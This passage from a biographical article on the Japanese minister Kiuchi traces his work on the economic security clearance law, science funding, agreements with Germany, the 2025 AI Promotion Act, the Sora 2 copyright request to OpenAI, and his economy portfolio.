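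Kiuchi had to settle how ministries would apply all this. In November 2024 he took the draft standards to an advisory council of academics and business, labour and media representatives. One member pressed the government on how likely harm had to be before a ministry could classify information. The law refers only to a risk of harm, but the draft appeared to assume some degree of probability. After a public consultation, Kiuchi chaired a half-hour meeting of senior officials from some twenty ministries and agencies on 21 January 2025, and he and Ishiba met the advisory council the next day. Ishiba told the council that he had wanted the standards as early as possible to give ministries and companies time to prepare. The cabinet adopted them on 31 January, which left three and a half months for preparation.

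Critics objected to the scope of the secrecy and to the background checks, which extend to the nationality of family members. The first complaint has some basis, because the definition in the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024), extends to "innovative technologies" connected with infrastructure and supplies, which could include a great deal of ordinary research. Takaichi had answered that the government would not broaden the scope "immoderately", according to a Kyodo report carried by Nordot. When the cabinet adopted Kiuchi's standards, the Asahi newspaper raised concerns about privacy and the business daily Nikkei called for transparency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Implements Economic Security Information Handler Evaluation System*.

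The government responded to privacy concerns by saying that checks require consent, that employers may not punish anyone for refusing, and that officials may not use the results for other purposes. This is a real protection, although someone whose job requires a clearance may not feel free to refuse. In 2012, when Kiuchi was fighting the proposed human rights commission, he argued that vague definitions would let officials stretch their powers. Critics of the clearance law had much the same worry about its definitions, although it affects far fewer people and requires their consent.

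The government's first report to the Diet on the system, published in June 2026, covers the period from May to December 2025. Kiuchi was minister for the first five of those seven and a half months.

| | May to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designations of secret information | 20, by nine ministries and agencies |
| Background checks requested | 217, by eleven ministries and agencies |
| Clearances completed | 18, in two ministries and agencies |
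| Clearances refused | 0 |
| People who declined a check | 3 |
| People who withdrew their consent | 2 |
| Companies approved to receive information | 0 |

Most of the 217 checks were apparently still under way at the end of the year. A transitional rule let ministries name people without a clearance to handle the information until 14 May 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) led with the number of clearances, but the lack of companies is more damaging because helping business was one of the main arguments for the law.

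Members of the advisory council said so when they met in June 2026 under Onoda. One pointed out that the law protects information so that people can use it, and that the ministries seemed to have concentrated on their own arrangements. The member asked the government to find out whether companies knew about the scheme, whether they wanted the information and whether the cost of secure facilities was putting them off. Officials replied that they had predicted a few dozen designations in the first year, so 20 was not far off. They added that several ministries were now considering companies for approval and that the economy ministry was helping to pay for secure facilities. Their reply explains the slow start but doesn't show that companies wanted what the system offered.

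The council also discussed a privacy lapse in which a ministry had given the Cabinet Office information about somebody who had refused a check. Officials said that the person had suffered no disadvantage and that they had reminded every ministry of the rules. With so few cases, it's too early to judge how well the safeguards work.

### Money for science and protection against leaks

Kiuchi gave the fullest account of his science policy in the interview that JST translated, while ministries were still negotiating their budgets. He thought Japan needed, first of all, more money for research in general. Some of it should be basic funding, which a university receives every year and can spend on steady, long-term work. The rest should be competitive grants, which go to the best proposals or to fields the government wants to develop.

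He used Germany as his model, saying that over the previous decade it had kept increasing both kinds of funding and had raised the basic budgets of public institutes such as the Max Planck Society every year. German research papers had held their place in international rankings while Japan's had slipped. He also noted that Germany's GDP had risen, but this is the weakest part of the comparison, because inflation-adjusted German output fell in both 2023 and 2024. The comparison of research papers is better, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from basic funding.

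Kiuchi blamed Japan's decline partly on a lack of money, but also on researchers having less time for research and too few support staff. The share of students going on to a doctorate had stagnated, and those who finished one had too few careers to choose from. Steady basic funding could help with some of this, because a university that can count on its income can offer longer contracts. He had visited the national institutes for quantum science and atomic energy and found "extremely outdated facilities", with too few staff and too little money to do what the state expected of them.

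He also wanted tighter protection against technology leaks. According to CISTEC, an advisory council to the economy ministry had explained in April 2024 that the government can tighten controls on goods once it learns of a military use, but technology is much harder to control after it has been transferred, and a civilian project can acquire military uses years later. Kiuchi listed steps the government was already taking, including screening foreign students, researchers and investors more closely and having scientists disclose more about their outside ties. The Cabinet Office would add standard procedures and help institutes obtain reviews from outside experts.

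In the same interview he called for an open research environment, more international collaboration and more young researchers from abroad. These aims conflict with screening, which takes time that scientists already lack and may discourage some of the foreigners Japan wants to attract. Kiuchi said research needs both openness and security, but he didn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

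He hoped that the next five-year science plan, the Seventh Basic Plan, would secure budgets and train more people. He could press for this, but universities' basic funding came from the education ministry's budget, and he lost the science portfolio in October 2025, about six months before the plan was due to begin. The plan's results therefore cannot fairly be attributed to him alone.

### The agreements with Germany

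On 26 June 2025 in Berlin, Kiuchi signed two agreements with Dorothee Bär, Germany's minister for research, technology and space. Bär was already working on new agreements when she accompanied the German president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, to Japan earlier that month, according to Kuhrt (2025), in *Germany and Japan embark on a new mission*.

The first, the Cabinet Office's *Letter of Intent on strengthening cooperation in Science, Technology and Innovation*, lists quantum technology, nuclear fusion and AI-based robotics as fields for possible cooperation. The two governments planned to compare how they fund high-risk research, Japan through its Moonshot programme and Germany through SPRIND, its agency for disruptive innovation. They also agreed to hold talks on research security. The letter creates no legal obligations and commits no money.

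The space agreement, the Cabinet Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, continued a partnership the two countries set up in March 2020. It runs for five years and is not binding either. It provides for joint projects, exchanges of data and scientists, and help for business partnerships. An attached list of topics, which Germany proposed, includes radar observation of the Earth, laser communication, tracking objects in orbit and research on the International Space Station. Any project needs a separate arrangement between the agencies carrying it out.

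The next day Kiuchi visited the German Aerospace Center, DLR, at Oberpfaffenhofen in Bavaria. He toured its satellite control centre and its robotics institute, which was working on a Japanese-led mission to the moons of Mars, then due for launch in 2026. During the visit DLR and AIST, a large Japanese research institute, extended their cooperation to joint research on quantum computing, DLR (2025) reported. The heads of DLR and of AIST's quantum centre signed another letter of intent, but unlike the two ministers, they had their own laboratories and researchers to do the work.

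## The 2025 AI law and the move to economy minister

Kiuchi saw Japan's first law on artificial intelligence through the Diet a month before he signed the agreements in Berlin. The AI Promotion Act creates a central body for AI policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses of the technology, but contains no penalties. Kiuchi briefly held a separate post for AI strategy before Sanae Takaichi moved him to economic policy in October 2025.

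### The bill he inherited

Much of the work on the AI law was under way when Kiuchi took office. The government had set up its AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, in May 2023. A year later the council was discussing how to regulate AI, with Takaichi attending as science minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). A second group began studying possible legislation on 2 August 2024, two months before Kiuchi's appointment, and a draft of the joint interim report came out on 26 December. These dates come from *AI新法を読み解く* (Fukuoka, 2025), a guide to the bill by a lawyer who sat on the second group.

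Kiuchi's part began with the public consultation on that draft, which lasted four weeks and drew 4,557 comments, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 comments, roughly three quarters of which concerned topics such as false information and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 companies and organisations, many of which asked the government not to overdo its surveys and certification schemes and to keep its rules consistent with those abroad.

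Officials revised the draft, noting for example that a duty to label AI-generated content was one possible measure against false information. They told the experts that the changes did not alter its substance. Kiuchi took the number of comments as proof of great public interest and said people wanted legislation quickly. He promised a legal system that would be a model for the world by both promoting innovation and dealing with risks.

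One expert at that meeting, on 4 February 2025, was less sure that the two aims would always be compatible, saying that the state's basic duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh innovation in the short term. Another wanted the new central body to have specialist staff, a proper budget and independent audits of its more sensitive decisions. Kiuchi said he aimed to submit a bill during that Diet session, and the cabinet approved one on 28 February.

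The government justified the bill with figures on how far Japan had fallen behind. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about 700 million dollars in Japan and 67.2 billion in the United States, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. The summary also cites a communications ministry survey on the use of generative AI and a survey by the consultancy KPMG on attitudes to it.

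| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using it at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The first two rows support a law to promote AI. The last two could equally support a stricter law than the one Kiuchi presented, since 77 percent of the Japanese respondents wanted regulation and the bill imposed few firm obligations. The government argued that people would use AI more once they trusted it. That is plausible, but the figures can't show that a law without penalties would win that trust.

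### Through the Diet

Kiuchi explained the bill to the full lower house on 8 April 2025. He called AI a foundation for economic and social development and said it also mattered for security, according to minutes quoted by Nihon Jiji Shimbun. He later told the AI Strategy Council that the main questions in the Diet were about keeping people at the centre of AI policy, promoting innovation, using AI in national and local government, training specialists, and dealing with deepfakes, bias and discrimination.

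The governing coalition had no majority in the lower house, so it needed opposition votes. In the lower house's Cabinet Committee, the Constitutional Democrats and the Japan Innovation Party voted for the bill, while the Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), in the Communist publication Japan Press Weekly, dates this vote to 18 April, but the government's copy of the committee's supplementary resolution is dated 24 April. The lower house passed the bill that month, and the upper house enacted it on 28 May with the support of the same parties and the Democratic Party for the People, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

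The Communists objected mainly to military AI. Their upper-house member Satoshi Inoue asked for the bill to ban it, as Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) reported. The article warned that the law might lead to highly lethal weapons. This warning goes well beyond anything in the law, which deals with general research and use. But the government's outline names security as a reason to promote AI and mentions no limit on military uses.

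Committees in both chambers attached nonbinding resolutions asking the government for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human ethics, values and goals. The lower-house resolution also called for strict enforcement against deepfake pornography, especially where it uses images of children. It further asked for generative AI built in Japan on Japanese-language models, because foreign companies supplied most of the services people used. That request suited Kiuchi, who had signed a 2021 letter warning against dependence on China for AI.

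### What the law does

The law has 28 articles. It took effect in part on 4 June 2025 and in full on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's outline. Article 2 defines AI-related technology as the technology needed to artificially reproduce human cognition, inference and judgement, along with systems that use it to process inputs and produce outputs (Japanese Law Translation). The definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a medical scanner or a factory robot. Companies would probably have fought over its wording if the law imposed fines.

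Most of the law concerns the government itself. It sets up an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers, which can ask other public bodies for help. The government must write a basic plan for promoting AI research and use. It must also issue guidelines for responsible development, in line with international norms, and help set those norms.

Article 7 of the law requires companies to cooperate with government measures. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), it is in practice the only article addressed to companies. The firm warns its clients that they still cannot ignore the law, because the guidelines issued under it shape what people expect of a responsible business.

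Under Article 16, when someone develops or uses AI for an improper purpose or in an improper way and infringes people's rights or interests, the government can investigate, analyse what happened and consider countermeasures. It can then give the company guidance or advice and inform the public. If the conduct also broke the Penal Code, the copyright law or another existing statute, that statute's penalties apply. The AI law adds no penalties of its own, to avoid discouraging technological development, according to *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News.

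Both that report and The Japan News say the government may publish the names of malicious companies. The Cabinet Office's outline mentions only investigation, guidance, advice and providing information, so the power to name companies presumably comes from the last. Bad publicity could deter a large consumer brand, but it would matter much less to an anonymous seller of deepfakes, the kind of offender that worried the Diet most.

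### Kiuchi on the risks of AI

Kiuchi set out his list of risks on 30 July 2025, in slides on science policy published by the Foreign Press Center Japan. He named seven:

- easier and more sophisticated crime
- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- social unrest caused by false information
- effects on employment
- copyright infringement
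- effects on education

Each already happens to some degree, and a person or company is usually responsible, so existing law is a natural place to start. The proposal in the slides is a suitable combination of laws and guidelines. The guidelines would follow the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as chair of the G7 in 2023. Kiuchi argued for acting on both benefits and risks partly on the grounds that Japan's AI industry needed to become more competitive.

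Neither the list nor Kiuchi's remarks to the experts in February and June 2025 mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Slides and opening remarks are short and usually drafted by officials, so the omission is better evidence of the government's priorities than of Kiuchi's own views. The slides do describe Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024 to develop ways of testing AI systems, and list plans to collect information on big technology companies' safety measures. The request for alignment research came from the Diet committees.

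On 2 June he asked the council the broader question of what "humanity, or the Japanese" ought to protect as AI advanced. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records the answers without identifying the speakers. One member named human dignity, diversity, freedom of speech and trustworthy information, and said that social media combined with AI might shake the foundations of democracy. Another had heard from the head of a large recruitment company that American firms were hiring fewer programmers. This member thought Japan was well placed to benefit from AI because it was short of workers.

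One of these experts, not Kiuchi, gave the best defence of a law without penalties. The member admitted that enforcement was weak, but said that authorities with the power to punish often become too cautious to use it in unclear cases, and that without penalties, officials and companies could raise problems early. The member urged the new headquarters to take on cases that fall between ministries or in a grey area of existing law. The argument is convincing for companies that want a good relationship with the government, but weak for a company that declines to answer, because there is no penalty for breaching the duty to cooperate.

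In opposition, Kiuchi had suspected that a planned review would toughen the proposed human rights commission. The AI law also has a review clause, and the basic plan the cabinet adopted in July 2026 commits the government to keep reviewing the system actively. He could argue that the cases differ because the AI law deals mostly with businesses, not with disputes between private citizens. In both cases he wanted to rely mainly on existing statutes.

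Prime Minister Ishiba gave Kiuchi a central role in the next stage. At the June meeting, Ishiba asked for the headquarters to be set up by autumn and for the guidelines and basic plan to be ready by winter. The basic plan was meant to explain how AI would change daily life, especially outside the big cities, and to strengthen Japan in "physical AI", which combines AI with robots. In September, Ishiba gave Kiuchi the added title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Kiuchi held the title for less than two months and had left by the time the headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December.

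### Sora 2

The law's first prominent case came within weeks of its taking full effect. OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, and users soon shared clips imitating well-known anime and manga characters. Kiuchi, who was also responsible for intellectual property, told a Cabinet Office press conference that the government had asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright. He called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures", according to Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content*.

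This was a request, not an order. Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025) reported that officials hinted they might turn to the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not comply voluntarily, and that the company was looking into sharing revenue. Shiozaki, a member of the Diet, wrote that if things did not improve, the government should consider using Article 16 to ask OpenAI how Sora 2 worked, how it filtered requests and how it had responded to demands for deletion (Comics Beat). That would have been a sensible use of the law, because rights holders have trouble proving infringement without this information.

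The case also exposed a difficulty with leaving copyright to existing law. At the June meeting, an expert had said that both foreign and Japanese AI companies were free to train their systems on published works in Japan. The expert feared that foreign tools with unclear rights would take over the market. CODA, an association that defends Japanese content against piracy overseas, took a narrower view. In a letter to OpenAI on 27 October, CODA (2025) argued that copying particular works during training may itself be infringement if the tool's output reproduces them. The AI law does not settle this question. Kiuchi's request was a quick way to put pressure on the company, but it left rights holders with the same uncertain copyright law. He had changed jobs by the time CODA wrote.

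### Economy minister under Takaichi

Takaichi became prime minister on 21 October 2025 and made Kiuchi Minister of State for Economic and Fiscal Policy and minister in charge of growth strategy. He also became responsible for wage increases, start-ups, social security reform, regulatory reform and preparations for outbreaks of infectious disease. The official list of his posts from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan includes neither the AI nor the digital portfolio under Takaichi, though at least one news site wrongly credited him with both in 2026. By that November, Furukawa was in charge of digital affairs.

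In the 2026 general election he won his seat for the eighth time, and Takaichi reappointed him to all his posts. In his official election statement, he adapted the government's 17 strategic fields to Hamamatsu and neighbouring Kosai, and divided public investment into two kinds. "Crisis management investment" is meant to protect people through disaster defences, medicine, cyber defence and secure supplies of food and energy. "Growth investment", which includes AI and semiconductors, is meant to earn money abroad and raise wages. Kiuchi described AI and semiconductors as the heart of a digital society and wanted to develop them in Japan to create jobs. He also promised to earn foreign currency with Hamamatsu's optical technology and to bring in profits from manga, anime and AI.

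The list is much wider than the energy research he wanted the state to fund in 2010. It includes ports, shipbuilding and most of the industries that voters in his district might work in. It does not show which fields would lose funding if money ran short.

On fiscal policy, the statement uses Takaichi's slogan of "responsible and proactive" public finance. Kiuchi promised that spending would not be mere handouts, but also wrote that the government had to spend money on the public while rising prices strained household budgets. He expected this to lift consumption and then incomes. Prices were falling when he called for higher inflation in 2012. Now that they are rising, extra demand is more likely to push them up further, so his case for spending depends more on whether the investment makes the economy more productive.

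Investors had doubts about the government's finances by the time Takaichi reshuffled her cabinet on 17 September 2026. She planned to cut the consumption tax on food from eight percent to one percent for two years from April 2027, but had not said how she would cover a shortfall of about ten trillion yen. The yield on ten-year government bonds had passed three percent for the first time in three decades, according to *Japan PM projects stability with Cabinet reshuffle but remains ‘on thin ice’* (Sim, 2026). Higher yields make government borrowing more expensive, including borrowing for the investments Kiuchi was promoting.

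Takaichi kept eight ministers, including Kiuchi and Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama, who had taken Kiuchi's seat in 2005. Their jobs were now closely linked, since he was responsible for overall economic policy and she for the budget. Kiuchi lost regulatory reform to Hiroshi Nakatsuka of the Japan Innovation Party, the LDP's coalition partner. This was probably done to give the partner a post rather than out of dissatisfaction with Kiuchi, who kept his main portfolios. A cabinet list published by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, shows Kimi Onoda as responsible for infectious disease.

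The same day, he said the government aimed to reconcile a strong economy with sustainable public finances, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Japans Kiuchi sagt, Ziel sei es, eine robuste Wirtschaft mit fiskalischer Nachhaltigkeit* (2026). Almost any finance or economy minister would state that aim. A harder test was the growth strategy's implementation plan, due at the end of 2026. When Nihon Jiji Shimbun profiled him that November, it was still unclear how the plan would set out investment targets for the next five years and the budget to meet them.
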